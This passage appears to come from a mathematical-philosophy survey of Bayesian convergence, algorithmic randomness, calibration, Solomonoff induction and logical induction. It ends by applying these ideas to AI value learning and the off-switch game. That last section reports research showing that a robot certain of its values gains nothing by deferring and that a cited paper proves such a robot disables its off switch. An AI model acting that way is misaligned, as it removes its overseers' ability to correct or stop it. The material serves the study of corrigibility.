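| Verifiable or refutable | A 1 appears somewhere | A comeagre set, for every such prior |
| Decidable in the limit | There is exactly one 1 | A comeagre set, for every such prior |
| Verifiable only in the limit | Eventually all 0s | A comeagre set for the fair-coin prior, a meagre set for any open-minded prior |
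| One step higher | The proportion of 1s tends to one half | A meagre set for the fair-coin prior, a comeagre set for a prior that starts with every bias equally likely |

### Streams that pass every computable test

Lévy's theorem shows that the success set has probability one, but not which streams are in it. Algorithmic randomness, a branch of computability theory, makes it possible to identify many of them by defining what it means for a single stream to be random for a given prior.

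A stream is random if it has none of the properties that the prior gives probability zero and that a computer program can test for in some specified way. The restriction to testable properties is needed because every stream has the property of being that particular stream. The fair-coin prior gives each such property probability zero, so without the restriction it would have no random streams. There are only countably many programs, so the streams that pass all the tests of a given kind have probability one.

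The weakest version that Zaffora Blando uses is Kurtz randomness. Suppose a program lists finite strings, and the learner is certain that the stream will begin with one of them. A stream is Kurtz random if it begins with a string from every such list. For the fair-coin prior, one such list consists of all strings that contain a 1, so the all-0 stream isn't Kurtz random.

Martin-Löf randomness requires a stream to pass more tests. Each test is a program that produces an infinite series of lists, and the prior must give a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ to the stream beginning with a string from the nth list. A stream fails the test if it begins with a string from every list. For example, suppose the nth list contains every string of n matching pairs, so that 00 11 11 is in the third list. Under the fair-coin prior, the probability that a stream begins with a string from the nth list is exactly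 1/2ⁿ, and a stream made entirely of matching pairs fails the test. Somebody who bet everything, at even odds, on the second bit of each pair matching the first would double their money with every pair of that stream. The mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that a stream is Martin-Löf random exactly when no strategy in a broad class of such betting strategies can win unlimited money on it.

For the fair-coin prior, the proportion of 1s tends to one half on every Martin-Löf random stream, but not on every Kurtz random stream.

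We can also write a test for the streams that defeat the learner with the two devices. Let the nth list contain every string in which, for some m ≥ n, a 1 at position m is followed immediately by m + 1 zeros and later by another 1. A fair coin produces such a string with probability at most 1/2^(n+1), and the stopping device is even less likely to produce one. The stream with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on begins with a string from every list, as does every other stream on which the posterior for H keeps crossing one half. These streams are therefore not Martin-Löf random for this learner's prior.

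Huttegger and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for Schnorr randomness, which lies between Kurtz and Martin-Löf randomness. Its tests are Martin-Löf tests in which a program can also calculate the probability of each list. The result covers all non-negative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose expected value a program can calculate. For a computable prior, a Kurtz random stream is Schnorr random exactly when the learner's estimates of all these quantities converge to the truth. So if a stream is Kurtz random but not Schnorr random, the learner's estimates of at least one of these quantities fail to converge to the truth.

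If the expected value need not be computable, even Martin-Löf randomness isn't enough to guarantee convergence to the truth. There is a stream, random in this sense for the fair-coin prior, for which a program can list all the finite strings that come before it in dictionary order. Suppose the fair-coin learner asks whether the stream it observes comes before this one, when it is in fact observing this one. The right answer is no, but after n bits the learner's posterior for "yes" is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the rest of the stream. This number is at least one half whenever the next bit is 1, which happens infinitely often, so the posterior doesn't converge to 0. Huttegger and colleagues show that a stricter notion, density randomness, excludes such cases.

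### Streams that guarantee success on easier questions

Kurtz randomness is enough for some easier questions, such as whether the first 1 appears at an even position. Under the fair-coin prior, the probability of this is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. No fixed number of bits can settle the question, because any event settled by n tosses has a probability that is a whole multiple of 1/2ⁿ, and 1/3 is not. But a program that reads until the first 1 will answer it on every stream except the all-0 stream, which has probability zero. Zaffora Blando proves that a learner succeeds on every Kurtz random stream whenever a program can calculate the quantity being estimated, to any accuracy, on a set of streams with probability one. (The set must also be fairly simple, but this loses no generality.) If the prior has full support, the Kurtz random streams are comeagre.

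For the computable version of class 1, Zaffora Blando uses genericity, a notion from topology. A stream is 1-generic if, for every program that lists finite strings, it either begins with one of the listed strings or has some beginning that no listed string extends. The all-0 stream is not 1-generic, because a program can list the strings 1, 01, 001 and so on. The stream begins with none of these strings, but each of its beginnings can be extended to one of them.

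Some beginning of a 1-generic stream thus either verifies or rules out each hypothesis that a program could verify, so every learner with full support succeeds on these hypotheses. Rutger Kuyper and Sebastiaan Terwijn proved in 2014 that every quantity in the computable version of class 1 is continuous at every 1-generic stream. By the earlier proof, every learner with full support therefore succeeds on all these quantities there too. The 1-generic streams are comeagre.

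But most learners don't expect to see these streams. The proportion of 1s in every 1-generic stream swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1, because for any given length, a program can list the longer strings that reach either extreme. The fair-coin learner therefore gives the set of all these streams a probability of zero.

More generally, no stream is both 1-generic and Martin-Löf random for a computable prior with full support. Every stream that isn't random fails a single Martin-Löf test, the universal test, by beginning with a string from each of the test's lists. Any finite string has a computable continuation with prior probability zero, and such a continuation is never random. So every finite string can be extended to begin with a string from any given list, and a 1-generic stream begins with a string from every list. The streams that don't begin with any string from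 a given list form a nowhere dense set, so the random streams form a meagre set. Zaffora Blando uses this to prove the result about class 2, by having the learner ask whether the stream is Martin-Löf random for its own prior.

On a class 1 question, the success set is large in both senses, though partly for different reasons. The 1-generic streams make it comeagre, but they add nothing to its probability, because the learner is certain that the actual stream isn't one of them.

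### Agreement between computable learners

Randomness also helps explain when two learners will come to agree. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if the second learner gives positive probability to every event that the first does, the first is certain that their opinions will merge. The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer later proved the converse.

Suppose one learner has the fair-coin prior, while a second gives probability 1/4 to the fair coin and 3/4 to a coin with a one-in-three chance of a 1. The second learner's probability for a 1 on the first toss is 0.375. If the first hundred tosses include fifty 1s, its odds on the fair coin rise to about 120 to 1, and its probability for another 1 is about 0.499. Before any tosses, the fair-coin learner is certain that their probabilities will merge, but the second learner isn't, because it thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the coin is biased and the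 fair-coin learner will never find out.

In this example, every stream that is random for the fair-coin prior is also random for the mixture. More generally, Zaffora Blando proves in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* that for two computable priors, if every stream that is Martin-Löf random for the first is also Martin-Löf random for the second, then a learner with the first prior is certain that the opinions of a learner with the second will merge with its own. The same is true of Schnorr randomness.

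To see why, suppose the first learner gives a probability greater than q to some event that has probability zero for the second. For every n, a program can find a finite list of strings to which the second learner gives a total probability below 1/2ⁿ and the first gives more than q. The streams that begin with a string from infinitely many of these lists fail a Martin-Löf test for the second prior. But the first learner gives the set of these streams a probability of at least q, so some of them are random for the first prior. If the learners agree about which streams are random, no such event exists, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies.

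Agreement about Kurtz randomness is not enough for priors to merge in this way. Laurent Bienvenu and Wolfgang Merkle found two computable priors that don't, even though every stream that is Kurtz random for the first is also Kurtz random for the second. Zaffora Blando suggests that this isn't surprising, because Kurtz random streams can violate basic statistical laws such as the law of large numbers.

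Learners who disagree completely about which streams are random may never move closer to agreement. For example, if one learner is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that its chance of producing a 1 is one in three, no stream is Martin-Löf random for both of their priors, and no data will bring their beliefs together.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, show that one can define randomness by merging. They compare a computable prior with others close to it. Another prior is close if the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two priors give to the data so far, calculated using the first prior, never exceeds some fixed bound. The fair-coin prior and the mixture above are close because the ratio is never more than 4, so its logarithm is never more than about 1.39.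 They measure the difference between two priors' forecasts at each step by the expected logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the next bit. A stream is Martin-Löf random for the first prior exactly when, for every close computable prior with full support, these differences add up to a finite total on that stream.

Learners who agree needn't be right. If two learners divide their belief between the same two devices in different proportions, each is certain that their beliefs will merge. But if the 1s come at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on, both keep changing their minds about H forever.

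### Certainty that the stream is random

Zaffora Blando's classification considerably narrows Belot's charge. On any question that is decidable in the limit, a learner with full support succeeds on a comeagre set, so it has no topological reason to doubt itself. But Belot needs only some cases in which doubt is reasonable, and his best ones are questions higher in the classification. For example, whether the record of Hyperion's tumbling is periodic is a class 2 question, and the observer has good reason to be open-minded about it.

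The results on randomness address a different complaint, that the theorem dismisses the failures without describing them. Huttegger and colleagues reply that for a broad enough class of computable questions, the failure streams are exactly those that aren't random for the learner's prior. This helps us understand the failures, but it gives the learner no independent reason to expect success, because whether a stream is random for a prior depends on that prior's probabilities. If the learner with the two devices moved 1% of its belief to the stream with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on, that stream would become random for its new prior, because no stream with positive probability can fail a Martin-Löf test.

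A learner could instead begin with the streams it doesn't expect. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, imagines a student testing coins of irregular shape and unknown material. The student can't say exactly how probable each sequence of results is, but can write a program that lists ever longer sequences that would be surprising. Lopez-Wild proves that every such series of lists is a Martin-Löf test for some computable prior. This gives people more control over which streams count as non-random under their prior. But other streams will usually count as non-random too, and the student must then be certain that none of these will occur either.

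Someone might base this certainty on the laws of nature. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (Barrett and Chen 2025) discusses laws that require the tosses of a fair coin to form a Martin-Löf random stream. Such a law permits every finite string of results but makes it physically impossible for the proportion of 1s to oscillate forever without converging. A person who accepts the law has a reason to be certain that the stream is random. Belot's learner, whose prior is only a best guess about an unknown process, has no such law to rely on.

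The tests can at least give a warning. If the 1s come at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and 46, the first 46 bits already belong to the 22nd list of the test for the learner with the two devices, an event its prior gave a probability of less than one in eight million. A statistician who saw this could reasonably suspect the prior and replace it, much as Diaconis and Freedman recommend after a trial run on made-up data. A learner that only updates by conditioning can't do this, because every finite string has continuations that are random for its prior, and after 46 bits it is still certain that the actual stream will be one of them.

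## Forecasting the next observation and the limits of computable priors

A learner can also forecast the next bit and find out almost at once how the forecast turned out. Dawid proved in a 1982 article that a Bayesian can't doubt its own abilities even after a long run of bad forecasts. Huttegger traces the whole worry about Bayesian certainty to that article.

### Dawid's theorem

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that every Bayesian gives probability one to being calibrated in the long run.

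The theorem also covers much stricter tests, in which an examiner picks out days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the day before, including the forecast itself. The rule might pick every Monday, every day after a wet day, or every day with a forecast above 0.9. Let the error on a day be the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If the rule picks infinitely many days, the Bayesian is certain that the average error on them will tend to zero. The rule can't use the day's own weather, because an examiner who picked only dry days could make anyone's forecasts of rain look too high.

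The proof uses another martingale, the running total of the errors after the error on the nth selected day is divided by n. It is a martingale because each error has an expected value of zero, given everything the forecaster knows the day before. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the expected square of the total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale whose expected square is bounded in this way converges with probability one, and whenever the total converges, the plain average of the errors tends to zero. The forecaster is also confident about finite records. Before the first of 10,000 days, it is at least 99% sure that its average error over those days will be less than 0.05 in either direction.

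Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum an even chance of exceeding it. To the forecaster, the daily results are tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80% of the days for a year, the forecaster must still give the next day an even chance, because it already took the whole record into account when it chose the next temperature. Raising that chance to 0.8 would be incoherent.

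Dawid found this hard to accept. He wrote that forecasters are rarely well calibrated in practice, and that no realistic forecaster would be so sure of their own calibration. He thought that people should give probability zero only to events they can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board, and he didn't think long-run miscalibration was one. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a computer system for diagnosis, using them while they seem to work and replacing them when they clearly don't. He admitted that this approach is incoherent by Bayesian standards and might not lead to better forecasts. Belot calls his own argument a "sharpened relative" of Dawid's objection.

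Joseph Kadane, later one of Gong's co-authors, replied in a comment printed with Dawid's article that the certainty is not unreasonable. A forecaster with a complete prior has already decided how to respond to every possible record, including the bad ones, so Kadane saw no reason for the forecaster to change the prior when a bad record arrives. But he also pointed out that nobody could write down such a prior, because it would have to account for every future discovery that might bear on the weather. I think this helps Dawid's argument, because if any prior that a person can state is only a rough substitute for the complete one, a bad record is a good reason to replace it.

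### A stream that contradicts every forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated on every possible stream, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that there is no such forecaster. In his counterexample, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if the forecast x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. It therefore rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

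Dawid's comment on Oakes used a simpler example that involves no chance. Call a day high if the forecast of a 1 is at least one half, and low otherwise. The forecaster's contrary stream has a 0 on every high day and a 1 on every low day. The error, forecast minus bit, is therefore at least 1/2 on high days and below −1/2 on low days. At least one kind of day occurs infinitely often, and the average error on those days can't tend to zero.

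Suppose a learner starts with every bias of a coin equally likely. After seeing r 1s in n bits, it gives probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. Statisticians call this formula Laplace's rule.

| Day | Forecast of a 1 | Bit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | −0.57 |
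| 99 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50/101 | 1 | −0.50 |

The contrary stream alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The forecasts tend to one half, while the average error is 1/2 on high days and tends to −1/2 on low days. The errors cancel over all days, so someone who only compared the forecasts with the overall proportion of 1s would find nothing wrong. Dawid had noted that Laplace's rule passes this test whenever the proportion of 1s settles down, and suggested looking only at the days that follow a 1. On this stream, the outcome on those days is always 0, although the forecast is always one half.

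The learner can't notice the alternation because its prior treats the order of the bits as irrelevant. It gives the first 20 bits a probability of about one in 3.9 million, the same as any other arrangement of ten 0s and ten 1s.

Other learners have different contrary streams. The fair-coin learner always forecasts one half, so its contrary stream is all 0s. The learner with the two devices always gives a 1 a probability slightly below one half, because the stopping device may already have stopped, so its contrary stream is all 1s. On that stream it correctly becomes certain that H ("eventually all 0s") is false, but it still forecasts badly, because it keeps giving each new 1 a probability of only about one half.

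Belot notes that choosing forecasts at random does not help a forecaster if the next bit depends on the forecast it announces. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that randomizing can work if the bit has to be fixed before the forecaster makes its random choice.

### How common the failures are

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecaster is miscalibrated on uncountably many streams. He also found uncountably many streams on which every computable forecaster is miscalibrated, and concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid replied that these streams are rare in an intuitive sense, since every computable Bayesian assigns the set of them probability zero.

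Belot answered with a proof that miscalibration is topologically typical. In the Banach–Mazur game, if the record has L bits when Alter's turn begins, Alter adds 10L contrary bits. At least 5L of them fall on days of the same kind, high or low. On those days the errors are all at least 1/2 in size and have the same sign. Each of the L earlier errors can offset them by at most 1, so the average error on days of that kind ends up at least 1/4 from zero. Alter can do this on every turn, so the streams on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set. There are only countably many computable forecasters, so on a typical stream all of them are miscalibrated.

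The proof doesn't assume that the forecaster is open-minded about anything. The fair-coin learner fails on only a meagre set when the question is H, but it is miscalibrated on a comeagre set. Belot accepts that calibration in the infinite long run has little to do with practical statistics, but he disputes the claim that rationality requires people to be certain they will achieve it.

### Contrary streams that a program can produce

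If the forecaster is a program, another program can produce its contrary stream by running the forecaster and writing the less probable bit each time. A program can calculate a computable prior's forecasts to any accuracy, but if a forecast looks like 0.5000…, it may be impossible to determine whether the exact value is one half or slightly less. The second program can avoid this problem by calculating the probability of a 1 to within 0.01, then writing a 0 if the estimate is at least one half and a 1 otherwise. The learner then never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.51, so no computable prior learns to predict every computable stream with confidence.

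The philosopher Hilary Putnam first gave an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as a conflict between two reasonable demands on a universal method of prediction. The method should eventually pick up every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method can do both.

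Any particular gap is easy to fill, but the altered learner has a new contrary stream. If Laplace's learner moves 1% of its prior to the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, …, it will learn to predict that stream. Its first forecast of a 1 is now 0.495, so its new contrary stream begins with a 1. That 1 rules out the alternating stream, and from then on the learner follows Laplace's rule as before, so the contrary stream continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. As Putnam put it, "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*).

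A Bayesian learner can fail even in a simple world. Putnam's argument applies even if nature is bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute, although Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, it isn't. The stream that defeats Laplace's rule is about as simple as a stream can be.

Computability matters to this debate because the theory is meant to apply to people and machines. Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, argues that an account of rationality for finite agents is unsatisfactory if it demands something no finite agent can do, such as working out which programs will halt. This is a difficulty for the reply that gives up countable additivity, because Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no merely finitely additive probability is computable. Lopez-Wild concludes that real agents should have countably additive beliefs. The modest learners described earlier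 can still make computable forecasts, since they give finite strings the same probabilities as ordinary priors do. But those probabilities don't determine the learners' doubt about the infinite stream, so a program that calculates them doesn't specify that doubt.

### Solomonoff's universal mixture

A single prior can learn to predict every computable stream if the prior itself doesn't have to be computable. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed mixing all the computable priors, each with some positive weight. Some of these priors put all their probability on a single computable stream.

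Suppose such a stream has a weight of 1/1000 in the mixture. The mixture then gives the bits seen so far, however many there are, a probability of at least 1/1000. This probability is the product of the mixture's forecasts for those bits. If ten of the forecasts were one half or less, the product would be at most 1/1024, so at most nine forecasts can be that low. By the same reasoning, at most 687 can be 0.99 or less. The forecasts for the actual bits must therefore tend to 1.

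This also shows that the mixture isn't computable. If it were, it would have a computable contrary stream (with the same allowance for rounding), and that stream would have positive weight in the mixture. The mixture's probabilities for the stream's bits would then have to tend to 1, but the stream is constructed so that they never exceed 0.51. The mixture exists as a mathematical object, but no program can list all the computable priors without including a program that gets stuck.

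Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin found a way to include the programs that get stuck. A universal computer, one that can run any program, receives random bits as input, and the weight of a string is the probability that the output begins with it. Some inputs produce only a finite output, so the weights of s0 and s1 can add up to less than the weight of the string s. A program can approximate these weights from below, with increasing estimates that converge to them. But a forecast is a ratio of two weights, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate all the forecasts from below. The best a program can do is produce estimates that converge to the right forecast, without indicating how close they are.

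Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, studies such compromises using seven classes of prior that differ in how far a program can calculate them. Users of Solomonoff's method have to stop the approximation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this against two common defences of the method. Defenders respond to the complaint that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of universal computer by arguing that the forecasts converge anyway, and to the complaint that nobody can calculate the forecasts by arguing that computable approximations are good enough. But the approximations don't converge on every computable stream, so the two defences are incompatible.

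The mixture of all computable priors also converges to the truth about H if the stream is computable, because it gives that stream positive weight and the stream's posterior probability therefore tends to 1. The stream with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on is one example. But the mixture is open-minded about H, so its failure set is comeagre, and all the streams in that set are uncomputable. Its certainty of success therefore depends on the assumption that a computable process generates the data, an assumption Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate.

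### What computable learners can achieve

Belot worked out how much computable and uncomputable methods can learn under several standards of success. The strictest standard requires a method to predict every bit correctly from some point on. After any finite string, a method that always predicts a definite bit in effect guesses one particular continuation, and there are only countably many finite strings, so it meets this standard on only countably many streams. A looser standard allows mistakes to continue, provided that their share of all predictions tends to zero. A method can meet this standard on uncountably many streams, but they still form a meagre set. Similarly, when a chance process generates the data and the learner tries to forecast the chances, every forecaster succeeds for only a meagre set of processes.

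A program that always gives an answer is wrong about every bit of its contrary stream. In 1975 Karlis Podnieks described a program that sometimes gives no answer but whose error rate tends to zero on every computable stream. After n bits, it runs roughly the first log₂ n programs on a list in parallel, waits until one of them has reproduced all the data so far and produced one more bit, and predicts that bit. It never reuses a program that has made a false prediction. If the tenth program on the list generates the stream, Podnieks's program fails at most about 1,044 times in the first million bits.

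Belot (2024) proves in *Mechanical Turkeys* that computable Bayesians can match this. The Bayesian's forecast starts at one half while it runs Podnieks's program. If the program outputs a bit after one step, the forecast moves by 1/100 toward that bit. If the program takes two steps, the forecast moves by 1/1000, and so on. If the program never outputs a bit, the forecast stays at one half. These forecasts are computable because, after a few steps without an output, the value must be very close to one half. If we count the more probable bit as the Bayesian's prediction, its error rate tends to zero on every computable stream.

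This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, since the forecasts never go above 0.51. The learner is nearly always right about which bit is more likely, but it has little confidence in its predictions. Belot shows that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a computable prior had such an error rate on every computable stream and its forecasts eventually stayed at least some fixed distance from one half. Some threshold within that distance of one half equals none of the prior's forecasts, so a program can always determine which side of the threshold a forecast is on. That program would give an answer after every string and have the same low error rate, but its contrary stream would be computable and would make all its predictions wrong. So for any margin, however small, there are computable streams on which the learner keeps returning to forecasts within that margin of one half.

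If success means that the probability of the actual next bit tends to 1, the streams on which a computable prior succeeds all appear on some list that a single program can generate. No such list contains every computable stream, because another program can compute a stream that differs from the kth stream on the list at the kth bit, for every k.

A computable learner that knows its data come from a computer program may also have to leave this out of its prior if it is to succeed on every stream in some easily predicted class. Number all the programs, and call a stream self-describing if it begins with k 0s and then a 1, and program k generates the whole stream. A forecaster can predict any such stream by counting the opening 0s and running the program with that number. But Belot proves that if a computable prior eventually favours the right next bit on every self-describing stream, it can't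 give probability one to the stream being computable. A computable prior that does give this probability one must therefore fail on some self-describing stream, even though another program could predict it.

### Logical induction

A computable learner is also uncertain about mathematics, because it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. Ordinary Bayesian theory rules this out by giving every logical truth probability 1 from the start. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines priors over the sentences of arithmetic. One well-known framework requires these priors to give every arithmetical truth probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such a prior, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. It follows that no program can compute one either. A weaker framework based on provability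 allows priors that formulas can define, but they still aren't computable.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them every day while a separate program proves theorems. The algorithm doesn't condition on a prior, and it is computable but far too slow to use. Its probabilities may be incoherent on any given day, but they become coherent in the limit.

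The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a strategy that a fast program can carry out, and the amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm satisfies the logical induction criterion, which means no such trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. To do this, it combines the traders' orders, with limits on their budgets, and looks for prices at which the combined order can make almost no profit. This is simple for a single sentence. If the traders together would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, they do neither at some price in between. If they would buy even at a dollar, the algorithm can charge a dollar, since a share never pays more than that.

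Logical induction doesn't get around Putnam's argument. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences that are each true exactly when their own price on a certain day is below one half, so they behave like the bits of a contrary stream. If the prices stayed well below one half, traders could profit by buying, and if they stayed well above it, by selling. The prices therefore tend to one half, although anyone who calculates a day's price can see whether that day's sentence is true. If we separate the days with prices below one half from the rest, the average errors in the two groups tend to 1/2 and −1/2, as they do for Laplace's rule. The calibration guarantees cover only tests that shift gradually from one group of days to the other as the price changes, because a continuous trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling.

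The method also differs from a countably additive Bayesian on questions about an infinite stream. Suppose a logical inductor receives the bits as axioms, has no other information about the stream, and every bit is 0. A proof can use only finitely many axioms, so no proof from these bits refutes "a 1 appears somewhere". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence the axioms can't refute tends to a limit above zero. The inductor therefore does not approach certainty that every bit is 0, whereas a Bayesian that gives the all-0 stream positive probability does. For the same reason, the inductor's price for H tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 on every computable stream. Belot's charge of compulsory certainty doesn't apply to it, but like the merely finitely additive learners, it fails to converge to the truth on such questions.

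Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a self-trust theorem. Roughly, if the inductor on day n conditions on its probability for a sentence being above p on a definite later day, its current conditional probability for that sentence is at least p, with an error that tends to zero as n grows. So if the inductor learned only that it would later be more than 90% confident of a sentence, it would now be about 90% confident or more. The theorem applies to sentences that a fast program can list, and here too the threshold has to be gradual.

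A Bayesian has exactly this kind of trust at every finite stage, even without countable additivity, because its current probability is the average of its possible later ones. The theorem is therefore a counterpart of that fact, not of Lévy's theorem. It doesn't imply that the later probability will be close to the truth. A learner can trust its later opinions in this sense even if its probability for H stays at one half forever and it never learns anything about H. The theorem also doesn't give a day by which the error will be small, or cover the possibility that the axioms are false or that the machine runs the algorithm incorrectly.

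## AI systems judging the reliability of their own learned values

An AI system that learns what people want by observing them must also judge how far to trust what it has learned. If the system is Bayesian, Lévy's theorem limits the doubts it can have. The standard models of value learning weren't built to address Belot's argument, so applying the theorem to them goes beyond the papers that introduced them. The examples about drinks, promises and approval rates illustrate this application and don't come from the literature.

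### Learning what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning methods use a person's choices to infer a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to obey it. The person knows θ, a list of weights for the features of each outcome, but the robot doesn't. The person is "noisily rational", meaning that they order each action with a probability proportional to exp(v/β), where v is the action's value to them and β measures their tendency to err. They nearly always order the best action when β is close to zero, and order almost at random when it is very large.

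A Bayesian robot starts with a prior over θ and conditions on the orders. If an endless run of orders would determine θ, Doob's version of the theorem applies, and the robot is certain that its posterior will concentrate around the true weights. In one of their proofs, Milli and colleagues use the related fact that the robot's estimate converges to the true θ if the prior gives that θ a positive probability. They cite Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 paper, which also contains the Bayesian estimate that never stops jumping between two wrong answers. Whether the prior meets Milli and colleagues' condition depends on the actual person, but the robot is certain of success either way.

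Learning a fixed list of weights resembles learning the bias of a coin, but some questions about values are more like H ("eventually all 0s"). Suppose a robot writes a 1 each time a person breaks a promise and a 0 each time they keep one. The hypothesis "This person will eventually stop breaking promises" has the same form as H. A robot that is open-minded about this hypothesis is certain that its beliefs will reach the truth, but they fail to do so on a comeagre set of streams.

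The theorem doesn't force any certainty when even unlimited data would leave the question open, as with Belot's coin of unknown denomination. Value learning has a simple case of this. When a person chooses between two drinks, the probability that they pick the one they prefer is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/β))

where d is how much more they value it. Someone who values tea over coffee by 1 and has a β of 1 picks tea 73% of the time. So does someone who values it by 2 and has a β of 2. No number of choices can change the robot's odds between these two descriptions. Milli and colleagues use this fact to show that a robot acting on its single most likely estimate of θ takes the same actions even if it is wrong about β, because the error only rescales the weights.

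The difference does matter if the robot has to weigh the person's preference against something else, such as a price. A more troubling description also fits the same choices, in which the person values coffee over tea by 1 but picks the drink they like less 73% of the time. A robot that allows for all three descriptions can see in advance that it won't be able to choose between them. Suppose its designers instead assume that β is 1, which the person's choices can't test. Unlimited data would then determine θ, so the robot would be certain that it will learn the person's values.

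Other ambiguities are temporary. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a person with one of two possible goals, where every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the other. It proves that after one such action, a robot's belief in the true goal stays below 1 even if the person almost never errs. For example, suppose tea is the only best choice under the true goal, while tea and coffee are equally good under the other. A robot that starts with even odds gives the true goal a probability of 2/3 after one order for tea. Each further order for tea doubles the odds, so the robot eventually learns the goal. If both goals had the same best choices, further orders would not change the odds.

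### A prior that leaves out the truth

A system can also be certain that it will learn the right answer even if its prior excludes that answer. Suppose people approve of some setting of a service 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, but the system's prior includes only two approval rates, 60% and 90%, each with probability 1/2.

Each approval multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. Each disapproval multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. After 100 observations with 70 approvals, the odds are

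(2/3)⁷⁰ × 4³⁰ ≈ 540,000 to 1

in favour of 60%. Chance makes a large difference to this figure, since 75 approvals would give odds of only 70 to 1, and 65 would give about 4 billion to 1. But the direction is clear in the long run. For any true rate below about 77% the system almost surely becomes certain of 60%, and for any higher rate it becomes certain of 90%.

Before the first observation, the system assigned a probability of about one in 9,000 to favouring the wrong rate after 100 observations. That figure would be right if one of its two hypotheses were true. If people actually approve 70% of the time, the proportion of approvals tends to 0.7 on almost every stream, but the system's posterior for "the proportion tends to 0.6" goes to 1. These streams are deceptive, and the system assigns probability zero to the whole set of them.

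A statistician could notice the problem, because if the true rate were 60%, the chance of 700 or more approvals in 1,000 would be about one in 30 billion. But conditioning only compares the hypotheses in the prior, and 700 approvals would be even less probable at a rate of 90%. The system therefore treats the bad fit as more evidence for 60%, and its odds for 60% over 90% pass 10⁵⁷ to 1.

This case is easy to fix, because a learner with a prior spread over all the rates from 0 to 1 would learn the right one. A set of priors wouldn't help if every prior in it left out 70%. Designers can't list the possibilities so easily for human values in general, and they may not know what they have left out.

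### Deference in the off-switch game

A value learner's confidence affects whether it lets people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to maximize U, but it is uncertain what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

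If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The person will allow the action if U is positive and prevent it if U is negative, so the robot gets the benefits without the losses. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good. If the robot has no doubt, it has nothing to gain by waiting, and it will prefer not to wait if the person might make a mistake.

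Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In general, the robot weighs its own uncertainty against the person's unreliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person is only boundedly rational.

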